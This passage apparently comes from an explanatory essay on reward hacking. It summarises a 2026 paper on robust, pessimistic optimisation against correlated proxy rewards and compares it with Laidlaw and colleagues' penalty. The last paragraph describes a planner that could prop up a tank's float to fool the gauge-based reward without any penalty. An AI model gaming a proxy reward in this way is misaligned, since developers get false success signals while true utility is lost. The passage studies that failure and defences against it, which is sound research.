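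*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) applies the same pessimism to every reward function with a given correlation to the imperfect one. It proves that the worst case can be written as a penalty similar to Laidlaw and colleagues' but somewhat tighter. In the example, the formula predicts that choosing the worthless state loses 1.73 standard deviations of true utility compared with a random choice, which is exactly what the agent loses.

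Their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' in five environments, partly because it optimizes the worst case directly. But it also had higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations. They did not test a choice among several fitted maps, so their results support pessimism in general more than that particular remedy.

Both penalties depend on r, the correlation between the carried and the intended utility. Developers can estimate r only from outcomes whose true utility they know. If every labelled tank has an accurate gauge, the estimate is r = 1 even for a map that uses the gauge reading in place of the level. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty is then zero, so the planner can prop up the float without being penalised.
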